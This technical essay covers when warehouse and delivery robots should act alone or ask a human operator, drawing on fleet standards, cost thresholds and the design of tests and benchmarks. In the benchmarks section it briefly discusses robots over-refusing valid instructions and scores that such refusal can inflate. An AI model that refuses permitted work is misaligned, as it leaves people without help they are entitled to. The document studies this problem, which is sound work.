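| Critical | The load to be picked up isn't there | Can't continue | Can accept |
| Fatal | The robot has lost track of its position | Can't continue | Can't accept until a person intervenes |

These levels describe what the robot can still do, not how much its delay disrupts work. A robot that can't get past a carton reports the same critical error in a side bay as in a main aisle.

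The standard also limits what the robot may do by itself. If it finds that it can't reach a point on its route, it must stop trying and wait for instructions. Fleet control might then send it another way or call a worker. When a robot fails at something it could repeat, such as connecting to a charger, it can report the action as "retriable" and wait. Fleet control can then tell it to retry or skip the action, or a worker can fix the problem by hand.

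When a worker takes over a robot, the mode they choose determines whether the robot keeps its job. In "intervened" mode, the robot keeps the job and can carry on afterwards. In "manual" mode, it deletes the job, so fleet control has to assign the work again. A worker who only wants to steer a robot round a pallet can cause an unnecessary delay by choosing "manual".

VDA 5050 also covers a question much like the chilled-goods robot's. A site can require a robot to get permission before it leaves its planned path to go round an obstacle. Fleet control can grant the request, reject it or put it in a queue. The robot repeats the request in its regular status messages, which it sends at least every 30 seconds. This helps because the network doesn't guarantee that any single message arrives.

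If no answer comes in time, the robot must behave as if it had no permission. VDA leaves the timeout and the number of retries to the people who install the system. Treating silence as a refusal is a sensible way to prevent collisions, but it doesn't get the robot out of the aisle, so the site has to add a fallback action. The standard does define a fallback if permission expires, or fleet control withdraws it, while the robot is going round the obstacle. Depending on the setting, the robot drives back to its planned path or stops and waits for a person.

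It also helps to know whether anyone has received a request. *8.2.6.4 Error State*, from the OPC Foundation's machine vision standard, distinguishes an acknowledgement, which shows that the message arrived, from a confirmation, which shows that someone or something has acted on it. An acknowledgement can come from another program, so it doesn't prove that a person is looking at the problem. In the meantime, the vision system tries to solve the problem itself.

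VDA 5050 does not set rules for priorities, congestion or deadlocks, in which robots block each other, so each supplier of fleet control develops its own. Two sites can therefore use the same error messages but handle a blocked aisle very differently.

### Aisles and cold stores

The robot carrying the chilled goods can't skip the object in front of it the way an arm can skip a paperback, so it has to go round, turn back or wait. The cost of waiting depends on how quickly someone answers. If a remote operator could get the robot moving again in 10 seconds, waiting in the main aisle would cost about $3.30 instead of $60. The threshold for asking would fall from 16.25 per cent to about 2.1 per cent in the main aisle, and would be about 1.3 per cent in the side bay.

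With answers this fast, the company could use a single threshold of 2.1 per cent in both places and never lose more than about 3 dollars on a decision. This may explain why a fixed confidence threshold can work well for parcel arms, but it is a poor reason to use one for a mobile robot that has to wait three minutes for a worker. A remote operator may also need longer to judge a narrow gap than to choose a parcel.

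In refrigerated storage, the harm from skipping an item depends on where the item is. A tub of yoghurt left on a cold shelf can safely wait for a worker, but once the arm has put it on a conveyor in a warmer room, the wait counts towards its permitted time out of the cold. Amazon's stowing robot returns items to a rack and tries again later, which does no harm to books. A chilled item handled this way could use up its permitted time waiting in the rack between failed attempts, even if each attempt took only 20 seconds.

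A retry limit doesn't prevent this, because it doesn't count the time between retries. A cold store needs a timer that starts when the item leaves the refrigerated area and runs through every retry. When the remaining time is only just enough for a person to return the item to the cold, the robot should hand it over, however likely the next attempt is to succeed.

When a mobile robot stops inside a cold store, its load stays cold, so the wait does little harm to the goods, but the robot can still block an aisle. Workers may also take longer to reach it if they have to put on protective clothing first. Companies have published very little about how often robots stop in refrigerated warehouses or for how long, so it is hard to say which problem is more serious.

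### Intervention rates in the field

Rojas (2026), in *A delivery robot completes 99.2 percent of its route alone*, reports that Baemin's robots, which deliver food on pavements in Seoul, covered 99.2 per cent of their distance without human intervention after two years of operation. Interventions per delivery fell to about an eighth of their original level, and one operator can now supervise more than 20 robots, compared with two or three at the start. Serve Robotics, an American company whose robots also deliver food on pavements, says that new navigation software has cut interventions by a third.

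The share of distance a robot travels by itself does not measure waiting, because a robot covers no distance while it stands still. Suppose a robot travels one kilometre and needs a person to steer it for eight metres across a road. It completes 99.2 per cent of the distance by itself whether it waits ten seconds or ten minutes for that person.

In Seoul, interventions per delivery fell by a factor of eight, while the number of robots per operator rose by a factor of about seven to ten. Each operator may therefore be as busy as before. If so, the company has saved on staff, but a robot that needs help won't necessarily get it any sooner.

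Intervention rates for humanoids are even harder to find. Agility's robots have worked 65,000 hours at customers' sites, but that total doesn't show how often people had to help or how long the robots stood still. A customer needs both figures to estimate what a stopped robot would cost. Figures from pavement robots are a poor substitute because warehouses have no road crossings, but their aisles are narrower and a stopped robot may have another right behind it.

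### How far practice follows the theory

The table shows what decides each step in these systems, and what can change the decision.

| Decision | What decides it | What can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Send a pick to Amazon's robot or to a person | Four checks on a photograph | The item and its surroundings |
| Retry a weak grip | A pressure reading and a limit of three retries | The quality of the grip |
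| Attempt a risky stow | Predicted success and time | The robot's recent rate |
| Call a Plus One operator | A confidence threshold | Not published |
| Send two parcels to the reject bin | A fixed rule | Nothing |
| Stop waiting for permission under VDA 5050 | A timer | The installer's settings |

None of these accounts describes a threshold that changes with order deadlines, congestion or the number of staff on duty. Some companies may well use one without publishing it. Warehouse software often records when an order has to leave, and a manager can change a setting by hand during a busy shift.

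A simple rule works almost as well as a more complex one where a robot arm can skip an item or get an answer within seconds, but deadlines can matter even there. Amazon's picking robot fails to complete about 28 per cent of the requests it receives. Suppose that after a failed pick, it takes ten minutes to send the pod to a manual station and pick the item there. If the order has to leave in an hour, the robot can safely try first. If it has to leave in eight minutes, letting the robot try first will make the order miss its lorry more than one time in four, so the request should go straight to a person, even though the robot's chance of success is the same. Amazon's software may already account for deadlines when it assigns requests, but Park and colleagues mention only whether the robot can handle the item.

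Several figures that the theory needs are also missing. Park and colleagues don't report how long customers' orders wait after the robot declines a pick. Hudson and colleagues want their robot to run without people clearing jams or restarting it, but their results for 100,000 attempts cover what happened to the items, not how often workers had to do this. Plus One Robotics gives a range for its response times, but it doesn't report how often an answer takes much longer or how often its operators choose wrongly.

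The gap matters most for mobile robots, although their fleet software already has much of the necessary information. Under VDA 5050, robots that plan their own routes share their intended paths with fleet control. A supplier could use these paths to estimate how many robots a stopped one will hold up, and call a person sooner when the aisle is busy. Fleet control would also need the robot's estimated chance of error, which the four error levels don't include. A robot can add extra information to its status messages, but the standard allows fleet control to use it only for display and debugging.

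## Testing when a robot asks

Suppose two robots each make 100 decisions, half in the side bay and half in the main aisle, always with a 10 per cent chance of error. The first asks in the side bay and acts in the main aisle, as it should. The second does the opposite. Both ask 50 questions, and both can expect 5.5 wrong actions, but the first robot's decisions cost 2,550 dollars and the second's cost 5,250. A test that counts only mistakes and questions would rate the two robots equally. For example, the measure in *PACT*, which divides accuracy by one plus the number of questions per step, gives both a score of 0.63.

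A high success rate can also hide physical harm. In *RT-Safe*, Xu, Ren and colleagues (2026) had eight vision-language models steer a simulated robot through busy city streets. They compared a version in which the simulator paused while the model was computing its response with one in which pedestrians and vehicles kept moving. The robot reached its destination in 91.3 per cent of runs with pauses and 94.1 per cent without, but collisions rose from 3.3 to 40.7 per run. The share of runs that reached the destination with no collision, hazard or traffic violation fell from 19.8 to 0.7 per cent. Most collisions in the version without pauses happened while the model was computing its response. The models were also told which version they were in and given instructions to match, so timing may not explain the whole difference.

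The number of questions is no better as a measure. *Ask When It Pays* (Zhao, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested four existing navigation systems that searched simulated buildings for a particular object and could question a program that knew the object's location. When questions carried no penalty, the best system asked 8.3 per search and succeeded in 26.7 per cent of searches. When each question carried a penalty, it asked 3.4 and succeeded in 26.0 per cent. Two of the others also succeeded about as often as before with far fewer questions, but the fourth system's success rate fell from 18.6 to 13.0 per cent.

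Dividing success by the number of questions creates a different problem, because a robot can score well by asking rarely, even if its questions are useless. Jiang and colleagues report the area explored per alert, which was 73 square metres for their learned rule. Spot explored 569 square metres per session without any alerts, so a robot that raised one useless alert in a session could score 569 square metres per alert.

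### What to measure

A test should report separately how often a robot fails to ask when it should and how often it asks when it doesn't need to, each as a share of the cases where that mistake was possible. If a robot should ask in 50 of 1,000 cases and fails to in 20 of those 50, it has missed 2 per cent of all cases but 40 per cent of those where asking was right. *Ambig-DS* (2026), a benchmark for data-science software, separately reports how often an agent asks on ambiguous tasks and on fully specified ones.

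*HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* scores an agent by combining the share of its questions that were needed with the share of obstacles it asked about. An agent can't raise this score by asking about everything. But the score leaves out the size of each mistake. Acting alone in the side bay raises the expected cost by 29 dollars when a wrong turn costs 400 dollars, and by 353 dollars when it costs 4,000. The test should therefore also measure the total cost of the questions, the delay to everybody affected, and any wrong actions, whether or not the robot asked first.

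The test's clock should keep running after the robot reports that it has finished. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) gives the example of an egg that was ready and then burned. A check at the wrong moment would miss the burning. Similarly, a robot could leave chilled goods on a warm loading dock and record a successful delivery.

Tests should measure warning time separately, because a correct warning can come too late. *Interactive Visual Gym* (2026) tested AI assistants that guide a simulated user through tasks. In one of its two environments, Gemini 4 Argon succeeded in 60.9 per cent of tasks when every reply took the same short time, but in only 33.1 per cent when replies took as long as the model actually needed. It lost first place to Muse Glimmer, whose score hardly changed. For a robot, the useful figure is the share of its questions that people answer in time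 to change the outcome.

The quality of the question also matters. Pathak and Krishna recorded what their models asked after a simulated robot arm failed. The models mostly asked about the cause they already favoured. In three sets of questions, 14, 3 and 0 per cent were about the cause they were least sure of. This had no effect on the results, because the scripted human gave the same reply to every question. In a better test, the reply would depend on the question. A company could show the robot's messages to operators who haven't seen the scene, and record how often they choose correctly and how long they take. Each minute saved by a clearer message is worth 20 dollars in the main aisle.

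Finally, the test should record what the robot does when nobody answers: where it waits, when it gives up, and what it does next.

### Which matters more, the score or the threshold?

Engineers can measure a robot's uncertainty in many ways. In *Confidence-Gated Robot Autonomy*, Gaus, Charaja and Haeufle (2026) tested whether the choice of measure changes what a robot does. They used programs that recognise human activities from video or wearable sensors. Each program acts on its answer if an uncertainty score is below a threshold, and otherwise defers to a fallback.

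They compared seven scores. Four came directly from the probabilities the network gives its possible answers, such as the gap between the top two. Two came from running the network 30 times with random parts switched off. The last combined three separately trained networks.

These scores have different scales, so the same threshold can be strict for one and lenient for another. Gaus and colleagues therefore compared them at equal coverage, where each score left the same share of decisions to the program. They then measured act/defer agreement, the share of cases where two scores lead to the same choice. On EGO4D, a set of videos filmed from the wearer's viewpoint, the other six scores agreed with the most common one, entropy, in 97.8 to 99.5 per cent of cases. Two unrelated scores that each let a robot act in 90 per cent of cases would agree by chance 82 per cent of the time, which is much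 lower than the measured agreement.

Measuring uncertainty by the gap between the top two answers instead of by entropy changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point. The threshold made a much larger difference. The program was wrong in 36.5 per cent of all EGO4D cases, but in only 19.9 per cent of the 10 per cent it was most confident about.

To choose a threshold, Gaus and colleagues minimise the average cost per decision:

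Cost = C_err × error rate when acting × coverage + C_def × (1 − coverage)

The tests covered ratios of C_err, the cost of an error, to C_def, the cost of deferring, from 0.5 to 20. At the lowest ratios, the program should always act. At 20, the best threshold on the uncertainty score fell from 1.0 to 0.236, so the program should defer often. For the robot with the chilled goods, the loss from a wrong turn in the main aisle is about 7 times the cost of asking and waiting there. In the side bay it is about 57 times, which is well outside the tested range.

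They also linked the EGO4D program to a simple simulated robot that had to go left, right or straight on through a narrow passage. A wrong choice could cause a collision, while deferring had a fixed cost. As they loosened the threshold and the robot acted alone more often, the average total cost rose from 1.52 to 3.73 units and the collision rate from 0.072 to 0.352. With the robot acting alone in 40 per cent of runs, four of the scores gave nearly the same collision rates.

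More autonomy doesn't always cost more. Here, a collision was much worse than deferring, and the robot didn't have to wait for anyone. In the main aisle, where acting costs 40 dollars and asking costs 65, letting a robot with a 10 per cent chance of error act more often would lower the total cost.

Changing the fallback from waiting safely to driving straight on raised cost and collisions substantially, though the comparison between scores changed little. Two tests of the same threshold can therefore give very different totals if their fallbacks differ, so a test report should describe the fallback.

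The simulation is too simple to predict how often a real robot would collide. Gaus and colleagues numbered seven human activities and converted each number into one of three directions. The directions therefore had nothing to do with the activities, and some wrong answers still led to the right direction. The main finding, that the threshold matters more than the score, is more convincing because it also held in the recorded data. But the finding applies to one type of program with a single threshold, and nobody has repeated the comparison on a physical robot.

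The finding also holds only if the program is reasonably accurate and the situation is of a familiar kind. When Gaus and colleagues trained weaker versions on less data, uncertainty became a reliable guide to errors only above about 33 per cent accuracy on one dataset, 58 on another and 70 on the third. On EGO4D, the program was more confident about activities it had never seen (74 per cent on average) than about familiar ones (66 per cent), which a test using only familiar objects would not show.

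### Checking where the robot switches

The threshold formula predicts where a robot should switch between acting and asking. Engineers can check this prediction by changing one quantity at a time. The table starts from the usual values for the chilled goods: a 10 per cent chance of error, a loss of 400 dollars, a three-minute response, an operator who errs 1 per cent of the time, and a delay cost of 2 dollars a minute in the side bay or 20 in the main aisle.

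| What the test varies | In the side bay, ask if it is | In the main aisle, ask if it is |
|---|---|---|
| Robot's chance of error | above 2.75% | above 16.25% |
| Loss from a wrong action | above $78 | above $678 |
| Delay cost per minute | below $11.67 | below $11.67 |
| Average response time | below 17.5 minutes | below 1.75 minutes |
| Operator's chance of error | below 8.25% | never |

Engineers should run the first row twice. In the first run, they enter the chance of error into the software directly, which tests only the rule. In the second, the robot estimates the chance of error from real gaps. To find the true chance for a given width, engineers can build a gap of that width from foam blocks and have the robot attempt the turn many times. If the robot switches at 2.75 per cent in the first run but at 6 per cent in the second, the rule is right and the estimate is wrong.

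The pass mark should be set in dollars lost, because a small error in the point at which the robot switches from acting to asking costs little. For example, a robot that starts asking at 4 per cent in the side bay loses at most 5 dollars on any decision.

Some tests should change the spread of response times but not their average, to detect robots that track only the average. With the accelerating delay cost used earlier for the main aisle, the threshold should rise from 16 to 43 per cent when the operator switches from always taking three minutes to the uneven pattern of one or eleven minutes.

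Other tests should change something that ought not to affect the answer. Pathak and Krishna moved the option "cannot be determined" from the end of a list of answers to the beginning. In three of the six combinations of model and failure type, the model chose that option in 78 to 100 per cent of cases when it came last, but in only 0 to 6 per cent when it came first. A test that always listed the option last would have made these models look cautious.

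### Slow, absent and mistaken operators

A simulated operator who always answers correctly after three minutes is more helpful than a real one. The test should draw response times from real records, including questions that nobody answered.

The test should also include runs where the operator never replies. Suppose the delay cost is 2t + t² dollars after t minutes, and the robot correctly gives up after five minutes and makes the turn. The question, the delay and the risk of a wrong turn cost 76 dollars in total. After an hour, a robot without a timeout will have lost 3,721 dollars and will still be waiting. If operators rarely fail to reply, a short test with randomly chosen response times may not contain any such runs, so engineers have to add them deliberately.

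Physical tests of timeouts can be simple. *From Companion to Guardian* (2026) describes a support system with a four-legged robot that raises an alarm when an older person seems to need help. After one sign of trouble, such as a fall, the system waited about 60 seconds before starting emergency mode. If the person's eyes then closed, emergency mode started about 46 seconds after the fall, and if the system saw the person lying down, it started after about 27 seconds. The test covered five situations, five times each. It confirmed that new evidence shortened the wait, but it did not measure the full time from the fall until a message appeared on somebody's screen.

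An answer can also arrive after the scene has changed. Engineers can test this by moving the object while the operator is reading the question. The robot should detect that the answer refers to an old picture and check again before turning. *Self-Improving Embodied Agents* (2026), a survey, recommends reporting how old an observation is when the robot's action takes effect.

The simulated operator should make mistakes at a known rate, sometimes give an unhelpful reply, and use everyday language. Some of these mistakes should be obvious, such as telling the robot to drive through a gap narrower than itself, to check that the robot's own safety limits still apply.

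A connection can fail at three points, and each needs a separate test. If it fails before the question goes out, the robot should send the question again or try someone else. If it fails before the answer reaches the robot, the operator thinks the problem is solved while the robot is still waiting. If it fails after the robot receives the answer but before the robot confirms receipt, the operator may send the answer again, and the robot must not act on it twice.

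Tests with one robot can't show what happens when many ask at the same time, as Waymo's cars did in the San Francisco blackout. To test this, engineers can switch off the lights in part of a simulated warehouse and confuse twenty robots at once. They should record the longest wait as well as the average, and check whether the operator can answer all the robots in one step and whether the robots start taking dangerous turns because the queue is long.

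### Replays, injected faults and silent trials

Engineers can look for missed escalations with a paired replay. They save a simulation's state at the point where the robot must decide, then run the simulation from there twice, once with the robot acting and once with the robot asking. Jiang and colleagues did this for 40 states.

One replay of each choice isn't enough if luck affects the result. With a 10 per cent chance of error, acting looks like the right choice in nine replays out of ten, even in the side bay, where asking is better. About 100 replays of each choice are usually enough to show this. At a 4 per cent chance of error, asking saves only 5 dollars, and showing that it's better would take more than 1,200 replays of each choice. Engineers can leave such close cases unresolved, since a wrong choice costs little.

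Fault injection means causing a failure on purpose, so the cause and starting time are known. Pathak and Krishna did this with their simulated robot arm. *EmbodiedMonitor* (2026) uses 17 kinds of disturbance in simulated household tasks. Some undo a step the robot has already completed, which shows whether it checks the results of its actions or assumes they worked.

Testers can also use injected faults to find when the robot should have stopped trying. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026), which tests coding agents, finds the point where an agent has enough evidence that it can't get past an obstacle. It then counts the useless attempts after that point, and the cases where an agent gives up too early or on a problem it could have solved. The same method would work for a robot with a jammed gripper.

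A program can learn details of the test setup instead of how to recognise a fault. Pathak and Krishna trained a classifier to explain why a robot arm had failed to put an object into a container. It was right 99.8 per cent of the time, but only 60.5 per cent when they moved the camera. One of the faults had shifted the container, and the classifier had learned where the container usually appeared in the picture. Engineers should therefore change the camera angle, lighting and layout between training and testing.

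In a silent trial, a worker drives the cart as usual while the robot's software, which controls nothing, records whether it would have acted or asked. This is a safe way to find out how often difficult cases come up in real warehouses. It also helps with staffing. If the software would have asked 40 questions in its busiest hour, one operator who needs three minutes for each could have answered only half of them.

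But a silent trial doesn't show how the robot's own choice would have turned out. It also doesn't measure response times, because nobody receives the questions. A company can measure these times by sending some questions to its remote operators as they arise, while the worker carries on.

### How many trials are enough

Suppose a company wants to show that its robot misses fewer than 1 per cent of the cases where it should ask. If the true rate were 1 per cent, the probability of n independent trials without a miss would be 0.99ⁿ, which falls below 5 per cent at 299 trials. The company therefore needs 299 trials without a miss to be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below 1 per cent, or 473 trials if it allows one miss. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below 0.1 per cent, it needs 2,995 trials without a miss.

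Only cases where the robot should ask count towards these numbers. If one decision in 50 is such a case, a company that waits for these cases to occur naturally needs about 15,000 decisions. Injecting faults is much faster, but it shows the miss rate only for faults that engineers thought of.

The trials must also be independent. Suppose engineers test 30 places ten times each, and the robot always makes the same choice in the same place. They have 300 results but only 30 independent ones. If the robot never misses, they can conclude only that its miss rate is below about 10 per cent. *From Companion to Guardian* used five runs for each situation, and five correct runs can't rule out a failure rate of 45 per cent.

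A good robot can easily fail such a strict test. If its true miss rate is 0.5 per cent, half the permitted rate, it has only a 22 per cent chance of getting through 299 trials without a miss. The company should decide the number of trials and permitted misses in advance. If it repeats the test until the robot passes, the 95 per cent confidence no longer applies.

The right target for the miss rate depends on how much harm a miss could do. In the side bay, where each miss costs 29 dollars, a 1 per cent miss rate costs an average of 29 cents per case where the robot should ask. If a miss could injure someone, 1 per cent may be far too high, and proving a lower rate may take more trials than the company can run.

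### What current benchmarks charge for

Several benchmarks published in 2025 and 2026 test whether robots ask for help or decline impossible instructions. The table lists what some of them penalize.

| Benchmark or study | What it scores | Does waiting for a person cost anything? |
|---|---|---|
| RoboAbstention | Whether a model declines a faulty instruction | No, it uses still images |
| QAsk-Nav | Correct decisions, questions and computing time | No |
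| *Ask When It Pays* | Success, reduced by a penalty for each question | No, the penalty depends on the type of question |
| *PACT* | Accuracy and number of questions | No |
| Pathak and Krishna | Cost of repairs and questions | No, each question has a fixed price |

*The Yes-Man Syndrome* (Yeke, Temirel and colleagues, 2026) introduces RoboAbstention, which pairs photographs with 6,069 instructions that a robot shouldn't carry out as given, such as fetching an object that isn't there. The best of six models, Gemini 2.5 Flash, declined or asked for clarification 39.0 per cent of the time. When several objects fitted the description, the models declined or asked in only 2.6 per cent of cases and usually picked one of the objects. Giving one model more explicit instructions and some examples raised its rate from 18.2 to 93.6 per cent.

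Every instruction in RoboAbstention is faulty, so a robot that refused everything would score 100 per cent. The improved model may also refuse good instructions, which this test can't detect. A realistic test needs both good and faulty instructions. In *When Robots Should Say "I Don't Know"* (2025), 50 people asked questions about videos of indoor scenes, and about 32 per cent of the questions lacked the information needed to answer them. *Exploratory, Communicative, and Deployable* (2026) makes 65 of its 241 tasks ambiguous, and *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) removes a detail from half of its household tasks, which are text-only.

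*Benchmarking Interaction, Beyond Policy* (Zorzi, Taioli and colleagues, 2026) presents QAsk-Nav, a benchmark that scores questions separately from navigation, so a robot that navigates badly can still get credit for asking well. The model sees a series of similar objects and must decide which one the user wants, and it can ask questions. One small model asked 2.7 questions per object and was right 7.5 per cent of the time, while Gemini 3 Flash asked roughly one and was right 93 per cent of the time. Zorzi and colleagues also measure computing time, which ranged from about 1 second to 178 seconds per episode, but the simulated user adds no waiting time.

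Zhao and colleagues set the penalty for a question by how much the answer usually reveals. Asking for directions lowers the score for a successful search by 21 per cent, while asking whether an object is the right one lowers it by 10 per cent. This fairly measures how much a robot can do alone. But if the operator takes three minutes to reply, a robot waiting in the main aisle blocks traffic for that long, even if it asked a yes-or-no question.

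A second group of benchmarks does penalize delay, but only the delay caused by the robot's own software thinking. In *RT-Safe*, collisions rose from 40.7 to 62.0 per run when Xu and colleagues let the models reason for longer, although the models' individual moves caused slightly fewer. *Embodied First Exam* (2026) has 1,156 tasks for 47 simulated robots, and in some tasks the world keeps moving while the robot thinks. According to *Self-Improving Embodied Agents*, GPT-6 Astra solved 23 of 54 such tasks when the world paused and 17 when it didn't. Each agent had only one attempt per test, so part of the difference may be chance.

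The two groups would be easy to combine. Zheng et al. (2025), in *Reflex First, Reflect Later*, convert the time a model spends thinking into simulator frames and advance the simulated world by that many frames. A benchmark could do the same while a robot waits for a person to answer. At 20 frames a second, a three-minute wait would last 3,600 frames, during which food warms, other robots queue and the object in the aisle may move. The benchmark should let the robot drive to a side bay while it waits, and in some runs the person should never answer.
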